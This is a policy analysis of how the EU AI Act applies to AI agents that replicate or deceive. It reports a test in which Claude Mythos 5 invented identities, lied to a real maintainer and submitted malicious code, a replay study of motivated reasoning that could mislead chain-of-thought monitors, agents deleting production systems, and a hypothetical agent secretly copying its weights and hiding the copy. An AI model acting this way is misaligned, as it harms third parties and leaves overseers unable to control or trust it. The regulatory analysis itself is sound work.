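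The earlier case was one of four that Anthropic covered in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four, Claude models gained access to real systems after testers wrongly told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Because the models had been misinformed, error is a more plausible part of the explanation than in AISI's test. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. This suggests such conduct is rare, although most of the transcripts did not involve an agent with internet access and a hard task.

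### The replay study

AISI could not tell from the original records when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. During the run, the model referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it was honestly confused, this was a bad error but not a straightforward case of lying.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from there. The researchers produced such a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, and removed wording that misleadingly described people as simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet was real. In some runs,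 they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a separate AI tool made up the responses, so that nothing reached the real internet. In others, they stopped and asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With around four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers counted preparing a further attack as continuing. When they added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

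In the last two results, facts about the victim had no visible effect on the attack, while an explicit prohibition stopped it 88% of the time. But developers can't list every prohibited action in advance. AISI, for example, hadn't thought it necessary to tell the agent not to deceive strangers.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, all from Anthropic (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5), showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

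Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer of them, so a lack of ability does not explain the pattern. The researchers consider it evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably directed at finishing the task, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm this.

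This is close to the sign of deception suggested earlier, a falsehood that appears when the truth is inconvenient. But a correct answer to a direct question shows only that the model could work out the truth, not that it did so during the attack. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the rest, the model apparently never considered the question. A court judging a person might call that reckless rather than dishonest. The invented identities are harder to excuse, because a model can work out that it is not several different people without reasoning about simulations.

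Motivated reasoning is also a problem for oversight, because developers often use automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought. In one incident at Anthropic, the monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. The EU definition would arguably cover reasoning that regularly misleads a monitor, even if the model was not trying to mislead it.

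### How widespread the behaviour is

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, for runs in which it did not, the main reason in its chain of thought.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
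|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

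These figures measure attacks, so they leave out deception that stopped short of an attack. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but tried to deliver malicious code in 8%. Both percentages may be too low because many of its runs ended early when it reached its text limit.

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so an easier target or a more capable successor might produce a different result. The attack rate for GPT-6 Astra is the least certain, because in 89% of runs the model wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It might behave differently with real people, but attacking these targets was against its instructions either way.

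Newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic worked closely on the investigation, and each has an interest in how the public understands the incident. AISI is therefore sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

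### Can a law avoid the question of motive?

Sceptics argue that words such as "deception" attribute human motives to a program that has none. One explanation of the July incident involves no such motives. AISI set a very hard task, in some runs an apparently impossible one, and used a model that its developer had trained to finish tasks. The model kept trying things until something stopped it. OpenAI has suggested a similar explanation, over-persistence, for some of its own agents' misconduct. The replay offers some support for this, because a plain instruction not to attack usually worked. Much of the evidence about the models' reasoning also comes from text they generated, which researchers have no sure way to verify.

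This is a good reason to be careful about words like "scheming", which imply a plan, but it is a weaker objection to "deception". People also lie mostly to get something done, and we usually still call that deception. Over-persistence may explain why Mythos 5 invented its identities, but they were still false, and the model used them to influence a person who had to decide whether to trust its code.

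Lawmakers also often regulate conduct without requiring proof of a motive, as the EU does with misleading commercial practices. A definition of deception for AI models could cover a model that makes a materially false statement to, or conceals a material fact from, someone who oversees it or decides whether to allow its actions. It could require that nobody instructed the model to mislead that person and that doing so would help the model complete a task or avoid a check. An investigator could look for all of this in the records of a run. The definition would cover the code submitted in July, even though the maintainer rejected it, but not the out-of-date tax rule, the detective game or honest persuasion. California's frontier AI law already requires developers to report one form of deception.

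The right response to deception still depends on why it happened. If models deceive people as a by-product of hard tasks, developers can write clearer instructions and stop rewarding models for reaching convenient conclusions. If a model had a lasting aim that it was hiding, these measures might only teach it to hide the aim better, and there would be a strong case for not deploying it. The evidence from July fits the first explanation better, but a legislator could require developers to report the conduct in both cases and leave the explanation to a later investigation.

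A rule about conduct also has to make someone responsible for that conduct. Mythos 5 lied to the maintainer, but neither Anthropic nor AISI had chosen for it to lie, and fraud law generally requires a dishonest person. Anthropic had trained the model, while AISI had given it internet access and switched off the filters. A law would have to specify in advance which of them must prevent such conduct and which must report it.

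## Can rules tied to applications reach these capabilities?

The argument that application-based rules miss autonomous replication and deception has four premises:

1. Application-based duties follow a system's intended purpose.
2. The ability to replicate or deceive belongs to the model, so it is present in every use.
3. A model can cause harm in a use that carries few duties, or before anyone has put it to use.
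4. The companies that build or deploy an application cannot see or fix the model's abilities.

If all of this is true, a law with only application-based rules leaves a gap, however strict those rules are. The AI Act also has rules for models, but its application-based rules are detailed enough to test the argument on. Most of the argument holds up, and its weakest part is the claim that builders and deployers can do nothing about these capabilities. They can do a good deal about replication, though much less about deception.

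### Rules that apply in every tier

Most of the Act's application-based duties do follow intended purpose. Two rules that bear on deception apply in every tier, however.

One is the ban in Article 5(1)(a) on AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Under the full wording, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

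According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when there is no intention to manipulate. This matters for AI agents because nobody intended Claude Mythos 5 to lie to a software maintainer in July. But the ban's text still includes the word "purposefully", and a court would have to decide whose purpose counts when neither the provider nor the deployer chose the lie. The case for applying the ban would also have been much stronger if the lie had led the maintainer to accept the malicious code, but the maintainer refused it.

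The ban fits even less well when a model misleads its own developer. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities and the developer releases it as a result, the wording might just cover the case, because the developer has made a decision it would not otherwise have made. But Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes the ban as concerned with covert influence on people and their cognitive autonomy. Applying it here would make the developer both the victim and the offender. The ban doesn't require anyone to test for deception, and it has no bearing on replication, because a model can copy files without influencing anybody.

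The other rule is the disclosure duty in Article 50. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act*, providers must design systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists AI agents alongside chatbots. It seems this duty should cover an agent that poses as several human programmers, as Mythos 5 did, although its provider could reply that it built the agent to work with customers, not to write to strangers. The duty only requires disclosing that the system is an AI, so an agent that does this and then falsely reports that its code passed every test still complies.

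Article 9 also requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A model that departs from its task without either cause does not clearly fit this definition. The requirement also applies only if the system's purpose has already made it high-risk.

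### Abilities of the model and of the system

The hiring tool and the coding agent described earlier run on the same model, so both have whatever the model has learned about breaking into servers. This is a good reason to deal with some risks in the model itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than making every agent developer build an overlapping safeguard. The same reasoning applies to replication.

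However, the model is not equally dangerous in every use, because the hiring tool gives it no way to use those skills. Instructions also affect the risk. In AISI's replay of the July incident, an explicit prohibition usually stopped the attack. So whoever chooses an agent's tools and writes its instructions has considerable influence over what the model does. A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend, namely that application developers did not give the model these abilities and cannot remove them by stating a narrow purpose.

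### Harm outside the high-risk tier

Agents already cause damage in uses that Annex III does not list. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes two cases from software work. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, leading to a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Neither agent replicated, and neither case clearly involved deception, but an agent that can delete a production environment has much of the access it would need to copy itself.

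An AI system can make false statements even when it runs a vending machine. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small office shop and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This looks more like confusion than deception, but the high-risk rules would not have required anyone to watch for either.

A model can also cause harm before it has an application. AISI's July incident happened during a test, and the Act largely excludes research and testing done before a product reaches the market. At that stage, a model may have no intended purpose to classify. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) similarly argues that general-purpose AI is hard to fit into a risk tier at any stage, because it is by definition not limited to one purpose.

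The Commission's broad reading of intended purpose could narrow this gap, although Mayer Brown (2026) still described the guidelines that contain it as a draft at the end of July. If the Commission adopts this reading, many general-purpose agents will be high-risk even when customers use them only to write code. But a provider could take its agent out of the high-risk tier by stating in all its materials that the product is only for software development, which would not reduce the agent's ability to copy itself.

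### What builders and deployers can see and fix

A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't inspect how the developer trained it, and can't change the weights either if the model is closed. The supply-chain rules on the European Commission's *Article 25* page partly solve the information problem. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The publisher of an open-weight general-purpose model would apparently need an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, which is hard to imagine for a model that anyone can download.

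Since the July 2026 amendments, Article 25 has also specified what a system's original provider must give a company that repurposes it for a high-risk use, including access for testing and information about known limitations and failure modes. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

For high-risk uses, Article 25 lets downstream companies learn something about the model's abilities. But a supplier can disclose only what it knows, and it will underestimate a model that sandbagged its tests. Article 25 gives the maker of a minimal-risk coding agent no right to this information.

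Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only when someone combines the model with particular tools and a particular operating environment. The builder of an agent knows more about the tools and environment. It can also choose another model, restrict the agent's network access or monitor what the agent does, all without access to the weights.

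### A coding agent copies itself

Suppose a software company uses a coding agent to speed up a slow set of automated tests. The agent uses an open-weight model hosted on the company's own servers. It can use a command line, the internet and a cloud account with a spending limit. Its provider sells it only for software development and prohibits every use listed in Annex III.

One night, the agent rents an outside server, copies the model's weights to it and starts a second agent there to share the work. In the morning, it tells the engineer in charge that it has rescheduled the tests but does not mention the copy. The copy keeps running after the tests finish.

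The ban on deceptive techniques probably doesn't apply. The agent misled the engineer, who might otherwise have shut down the copy, but nothing suggests significant harm yet. The duty to disclose that the agent is an AI makes no difference, because the engineer already knows. The duties on risk management, human oversight, robustness and supply chains don't apply, since software development is not a high-risk use. The model's developer may have separate duties if its model is advanced enough to pose systemic risk. But the application-based rules didn't require anyone to prevent the copy, look for it or report it.

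If a hospital uses the same agent, with the same model, tools and cloud account, to sort emergency patients by urgency, the agent becomes high-risk because Annex III includes emergency patient triage. The hospital becomes the provider because it has changed the agent's purpose. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the high-risk duties, which begin to apply in December 2027, are already in force.

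| Provision | Coding agent | Same agent in hospital triage |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a): deceptive techniques | Probably no breach, as significant harm is unlikely | Possible breach if a misled nurse makes a harmful decision |
| Article 50: disclosure | The engineer already knows | Patients who deal with the agent directly must know it is an AI |
| Article 9: risk management | No duty | The hospital must identify and reduce foreseeable risks |
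| Article 14: human oversight | No duty | Staff must be able to notice anomalies and stop the agent |
| Article 15: robustness and cybersecurity | No duty | The agent must withstand faults and outside attacks |
| Article 25: supply chain | No duty | The hospital needs help from its suppliers, but the agent's seller has opted out of one duty to provide it |

Article 9 is the most useful of these against replication. The European Commission's *Article 9* page requires the hospital to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the agent as intended. Given Palisade's published results, the hospital would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee copying by an agent that can run commands on a networked server. A copy could take patient records with it, which would threaten patients' privacy.

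The hospital only has to deal with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. But restricting outgoing connections to an approved list is a simple design measure that would probably have stopped the copy, and the hospital could take it without knowing how good the model is at replicating. In this case, an application-based rule handles a dangerous model ability quite well.

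The same approach is less effective against deception, because staff have to read what the agent writes. Article 9 requires the hospital to test the agent against metrics that suit its intended purpose, such as how often it ranks patients correctly. An agent that ranks patients well but misreports its other actions could pass these tests.

Human oversight should help with this, but it has a similar weakness. The European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that staff be able to understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, override its output and halt it "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure. A nurse who presses the button stops the agent in the hospital, but the copy on the rented server keeps running, and the nurse can't see it from the triage screen. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue more generally that there may be no safe state to return to, because agents can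 take irreversible actions, such as completing a transaction.

The wording of Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* would suit both abilities better. It calls for oversight measures that, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and responds to its human operator. If the hospital followed this, it would enforce the agent's limits with software the agent cannot change. But recitals guide the interpretation of a law and do not create duties by themselves, and this one concerns only high-risk systems.

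The robustness and cybersecurity rules on the European Commission's *Article 15* page address other problems. Robustness means withstanding errors, faults and inconsistencies, and an agent that sorts patients correctly while running a copy of itself elsewhere has no fault in the usual sense. The cybersecurity rules protect the system against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities. They would cover an outsider who tampers with the agent, but here the agent itself moved the weights, using access the hospital had given it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these rules and in their counterpart for general-purpose models, so moving the duty to the model's developer would not automatically make it clearer.

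Gardhouse and Oueslati also criticise Article 15 for listing familiar attacks, such as tampering with training data, but omitting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. This seems a little harsh, because the list includes inputs designed to make a model err, which could arguably cover prompt injection. But the list does not help when an agent goes wrong without an attacker.

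### Why better standards would not be enough

Gardhouse and Oueslati conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but is inadequate in practice. They want the technical standards for high-risk systems to explain how human oversight, data management and robustness should work for agents. They also want the AI Office to tell model developers how to address loss of control and risks that arise only when agents interact. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace.

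These criticisms mostly concern rules that apply to an agent but don't work well, while the mismatch argument is about agents the rules don't apply to. Better standards would help the hospital, for example by making clear that stopping an agent includes cancelling its passwords and checking for other copies. They would make no legal difference to the software company, because its agent is outside the high-risk tier.

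### The reply from affordances

Defenders of application-based rules have a good reply to the mismatch argument. An ability is only dangerous if the model has the means to use it, and deployers control many of those means. The model's developer can't control a customer's cloud account. In the example, the same network restriction would have stopped the copy at both the hospital and the software company, and would have been far cheaper than retraining the model.

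Advice to companies on agents is similar. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a provider's most basic task as making a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026) predicts that the legal question will increasingly be whether an organisation gave its agents too much power, with too little supervision and too few technical constraints.

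The reply is right about where many of the controls are, but this supports rules based on an agent's tools and access rather than its intended purpose. The hiring tool and the coding agent show that purpose is a poor guide to tools and access. A legislator persuaded by the reply should attach duties to any agent that can run commands, spend money and reach the open internet without approval, whatever its job is. This would cover many ordinary agents, so the duties would have to be light, such as logging outgoing connections and capping spending.

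Controlling affordances also has limits. A coding agent that can't install software or use the internet is much less useful, so deployers will face commercial pressure to grant access. Models can also obtain access that nobody gave them, as Palisade's agents did when they broke into a second machine. A criminal who runs an open-weight model is its deployer, and will ignore any rule about network access.

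Deception is harder to prevent than replication. To deceive, a model needs only someone who reads what it writes and believes it, and a deployer can't remove that without making the model useless. A deployer can check the agent's claims against independent records, or require a person to approve important actions, but that person may be relying on the agent's own account. Good rules for deployers could therefore prevent a lot of replication by closed models and by open-weight models run by careful companies, but they would prevent much less deception.

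### Risk-based does not have to mean application-based

A risk-based law can address the risk from a model or from the company that develops it, although people often use "risk-based" to mean that a law regulates uses.

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that legislators should define a law's scope by the main causes of the risks they want to reduce rather than by the term "artificial intelligence". He distinguishes between how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. He considers definitions based on applications precise and able to avoid covering harmless systems, but notes that they miss some risks and that new applications keep appearing. He finds that definitions based on capabilities cope better with technical progress but cover too much. For example, a definition based on the ability to move physical objects would cover vending machines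 as well as industrial robots. He therefore recommends combining several elements.

In a later revision of the paper, Schuett suggested that the Commission consider adding capabilities to its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. He thought specific applications would be less useful for regulating a future AI system that matched people across most cognitive tasks, and that the focus might then shift towards capabilities. Today's general-purpose models already present much of this problem.

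In one example, Schuett compares an assistant that reminds people of their friends' birthdays with one that can buy products. He treats the difference as one of capability, but the same model could run both assistants. They differ largely in whether they have permission to spend money, which is an affordance. A rule could combine capabilities and affordances, for example by applying to agents that have unsupervised internet access and run on a model that has replicated itself in tests. It would cover both the coding agent and the triage agent, but not a hiring tool that can only produce rankings.

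Ebers (2024), by contrast, argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that a genuinely risk-based law regulates the risks of applications and not the technology itself, so that it treats technologies with equivalent effects equally. He considers the Act's duties for systemic-risk models a departure from this approach. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and he doubts that anyone can specify these for a model with no particular use. Ebers discloses that CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported the research. Its members would benefit from lighter rules for models, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

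Ebers is right that "systemic risk" is vague, but his claim about what counts as risk-based is less convincing. A law can treat technologies equally, without singling out a technique such as neural networks, and still include a rule for any system that can copy itself to outside machines, whatever technique its developer used. One can also estimate how likely a model is to do this, and how much damage the copies might cause, without knowing whether the customer bought it for hiring or for coding. The estimate would be uncertain, but so was the basis for the list of high-risk uses, which Ebers himself criticises legislators for drawing up with little empirical evidence.

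His other criticism of the list supports the mismatch argument. Providers only have to run the Act's risk-management process for uses that legislators have already classified as high-risk, so he thinks the process mainly reduces risks and does little to assess whether a system is risky in the first place. He would prefer to judge the actual risk of each application case by case. This would cover the coding agent if the assessor considered its server access. But the assessor would also need to know how well the underlying model can copy itself or mislead people, and the company that trained the model is usually best placed to find out.

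## Systemic risk: how the EU attaches duties to the model

The AI Act imposes extra duties on the most advanced general-purpose models based on "systemic risk" rather than any particular use. Whether those duties cover autonomous replication and deception depends partly on the Act's definition of systemic risk, but more on a voluntary code that supplies most of the detail.

### The definition

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* reprints the two definitions that matter here. Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

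- it is specific to "high-impact capabilities";
- it has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
- it can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build on the model to their customers.

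Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have been recorded doing.

A tendency to mislead overseers easily meets the third condition, because every product built on the model can inherit it. Autonomous replication fits less well, because copies spread from machine to machine, and the owners of those machines may never have bought anything from the developer. The Qwen model that copied itself across three continents was also small, so a provider could argue that replication isn't specific to the most advanced models. The Code avoids this problem by treating self-replication as a possible source of a systemic risk, and loss of control as the risk itself. This reading is sensible because, although a small model can copy itself, keeping the copies running while people try to remove them probably takes a much more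 capable one.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission can also designate models whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) lists some of the criteria, including a model's autonomy and its number of business users. In principle, the Commission could therefore designate a small model that is unusually good at spreading.

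A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the European Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risk. This is the right approach for replication in particular, since people can remove the safety training from an open-weight model.

### The duties in Article 55

The AI Act's *Article 55* gives providers of these models four duties:

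- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

The article mentions neither replication nor deception. Recital 110 of the AI Act is more specific. It lists risks that international approaches have identified, including models "making copies of themselves", models that train other models, and unintended problems of control. It also states that risks can arise throughout a model's life and depend on the model's autonomy and access to tools.

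The recital, however, refers to falsehood only in the sense of disinformation and false content. It does not mention a model that misleads its own developer. Whether a provider must look for this kind of deception therefore depends on how regulators and courts interpret the general wording of Article 55. The Code makes the obligation explicit for its signatories.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

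A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risks. It must then fully assess the risks of each model at least before release, and again if, for example, the model's abilities change materially. The table shows the steps for loss of control.

| Step | What the Code requires | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Include loss of control, and look for risks beyond the four the Code specifies | Which further risks are systemic |
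| Scenarios | Describe how people might lose control of the model | How many scenarios to write, and in how much detail |
| Analysis | Test the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm | Which methods to use, and whether the estimate is a number or a word such as "moderate" |
| Acceptance | Define measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached, and add a safety margin | Where the tiers lie, how wide the margin is and how much risk is acceptable |
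| Mitigation | Bring the risk down to an acceptable level before going ahead | Which safeguards to use |
| Report | Explain to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable | What argument to make |

The provider has the least freedom at the first step, because the Code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

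To identify possible sources of these risks, the provider consults a list in Appendix 1.3, which is divided into capabilities, propensities and affordances. The capabilities include deceiving people, evading human oversight, recognising a test and self-replicating. The propensities include using such abilities harmfully and resisting changes to goals. The affordances include access to tools and computing power, and the list also covers the level of human oversight. A provider that follows this list has to consider what its model could do as a coding agent with a cloud account. The high-risk tier does not require this for an agent sold only for software development.

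Deception appears under two of the four risks. Harmful manipulation covers deception aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. In July, Claude Mythos 5 lied to a software maintainer, who was one volunteer reviewing code. That episode fits better under loss of control, where the Code lists deception as a possible cause.

Suppose a developer is about to release the model behind the coding agent described earlier. In one of its scenarios, the agent copies itself to a rented server and hides the copy from the engineer in charge. Tests show that the model usually succeeds at this on undefended machines. The developer might define three tiers:

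1. The model can copy itself to an undefended machine.
2. It can copy itself into a well-monitored company network.
3. It can keep copies running while people try to remove them.

The developer might then decide that the first tier is acceptable if it monitors its customers' agents, and release the model. A more cautious competitor with the same test results could decide that the first tier is unacceptable. Both could comply with the Code if they justified their choices, because the Code does not set an acceptable level of risk.

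Tiers work less well for deception. The Code requires providers to define tiers by capability and lets them add propensities. But almost any competent language model can state a falsehood, and how often it does so without being asked matters more. A provider could define its tiers by deceptive ability alone and leave out that frequency, although it would still have to consider the model's propensities elsewhere in the analysis.

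The security measures in the Code's mitigation step are unusually well suited to guarding against self-exfiltration. The Code counts AI models as potential "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Signatories agree to run models in sandboxes, keep a register of every device that stores the weights, and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. Signatories can instead use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

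These measures protect closed models. A signatory no longer has to protect a model's weights once it has published them, and the security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. These exemptions make sense for theft, since published weights are no longer secret, but they do nothing to stop an open-weight model from replicating. For these models, the important decision is whether to publish the weights, and the provider makes it using its own acceptance criteria.

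Finally, the provider sends the AI Office a report containing its justification, the conditions under which the justification would fail, and its test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant test. The report must also describe how the provider has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. The report is due by release, or up to 15 business days later if the office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report. The Code does not require the provider to wait for the office's approval.

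### Models in training

A model can copy itself or mislead people while it is still inside the company that trained it. The Act's duties for models depend on "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model in the EU for distribution or use, paid or free, in the course of a commercial activity. People disagree about how this applies to a model still in training or one that its developer uses but doesn't sell.

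On the narrow reading, a developer has no duties for a model until it is released. The AI Act's *Recital 97* supports this reading. It provides that the duties should apply once a model is on the market, and that the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used before then solely for research, development and prototyping. If a model copied itself out of a test environment during training, its developer would not have breached any of these duties.

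On the broad reading, the duties cover the model's whole life. The European Commission considers that life to begin with the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general abilities, and expects providers to assess systemic risks from then on. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold. This duty can arise before training starts, because companies plan their computing in advance. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and signatories of the Code agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

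The broad reading seems more convincing for a model that reaches the market. A provider that ignored loss of control during training would find it hard to justify the release in its report. But the AI Office may know very little before that report, because the early notification mainly has to cover the provider's estimate of the compute it will use and how it made that estimate. If the provider abandons the model after something goes wrong in training, the office might never receive a full report.

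### Models that developers keep for themselves

The question is harder when a developer uses a model in its own work, either for a few months or permanently. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. An internal model may also have more access to its developer's systems than any customer's agent would.

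IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, gives the narrow reading that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Recital 97 also exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

However, the next sentence of the recital provides that models with systemic risk should "always be subject" to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reads this to mean that the internal-use exemption does not cover such models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines differ slightly, counting internal use as placing the model on the market if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the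 EU.

Pistillo also finds support for the broad reading in other EU law. The Commission's guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and an EU regulation on deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. He considers the question open, but concludes that the Act could cover models that developers use internally as part of AI systems, unless a developer built and deployed the model solely for scientific research and development.

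Suppose a developer lets an unreleased model write and run the code behind its public chatbot. The model is arguably essential to a product, so the duties would apply under the Commission's guidelines. If the developer used the model only to study new training methods, it could claim the research exemption. That claim would be much weaker if its legal department also used the model to draft contracts, because research would no longer be the only purpose. A US company that gave no one in the EU access to the model could also argue that the duties don't apply to it, since the definitions refer to the EU market and Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

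The broad reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because a model that can escape its developer's control is just as dangerous if nobody sells it. But this reading relies heavily on a recital and on guidelines that in practice bind only the Commission. A developer that challenged it before the Court of Justice would have a serious case. California's frontier AI law avoids the problem by expressly mentioning internal use, and EU legislators could do the same by adding one sentence to Article 2 of the Act.

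### Is "systemic risk" too vague?

Carey argues that the Act's use of systemic risk creates more uncertainty than it resolves. He thinks the Act does not make clear which risks it is meant to prevent, and lets the companies that create those risks help define them. He also criticises it for regulating models closely while placing few duties on the systems built on them.

The first criticism is somewhat weaker now, because Carey was writing about drafts of the Code. The final version specifies four risks and defines loss of control. A provider that has signed it can no longer say it didn't know it was supposed to consider self-replication.

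His point about companies defining the risk is stronger, as the acceptance step shows. There are good reasons to leave some of this work to developers, who know the most about their models. Fixed technical rules also become outdated. Carey cites an EU rule on mesh size in fishing nets, which was based on the view that sparing small fish would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned this, because removing the largest fish left a poorer genetic stock. A replication threshold written in 2024 might have become just as outdated, given how quickly models have learned to install working copies of themselves.

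How much risk of losing control to accept is not a purely technical question. Developers have no special expertise in how much risk the public should bear, and they lose money if they delay a release. The AI Office could publish minimum tiers for loss of control, leave the choice of tests to providers, and revise the tiers every year without reopening the Act.

Carey's criticism about systems remains largely valid. Under the Code, providers must consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software into which others may build their model. Providers therefore have to think about coding agents in general, but the companies that use those agents to develop software still have no matching duty.

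### Can developers foresee what a model will do?

Developers might object that they can't assess risks they can't foresee, because a general-purpose model can do so many things with so many tools. The July incident supports this objection, since AISI's job is to test advanced models and it did not expect its agents to attack third parties.

However, the Act refers to reasonably foreseeable effects, so developers don't have to predict individual actions. Like the hospital in the earlier example, a developer can foresee copying even if it can't say when or to which server. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also tries to allow for surprises by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, and monitoring once the model is on the market. A near miss that could have caused serious harm is a reason to update the report.

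The objection is more persuasive against probability estimates. Nobody has enough experience of loss of control to know whether the chance for a given model is one in a hundred or one in a million, and writing "low" instead of a number doesn't solve this. Providers should therefore rely more on measures that work even if their predictions are wrong, such as sandboxes and limits on network access.

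### A standard that moves with the best models

Article 3(64) defines "high-impact" capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Carey calls this definition recursive. The European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change as models improve.

This is awkward for replication. A model released in 2026 might be able to copy itself into well-defended company networks. By 2029, much better models may exist, and the provider could argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. If the Commission accepted this argument, the special duties would end, although the model would be as capable as it was in 2026.

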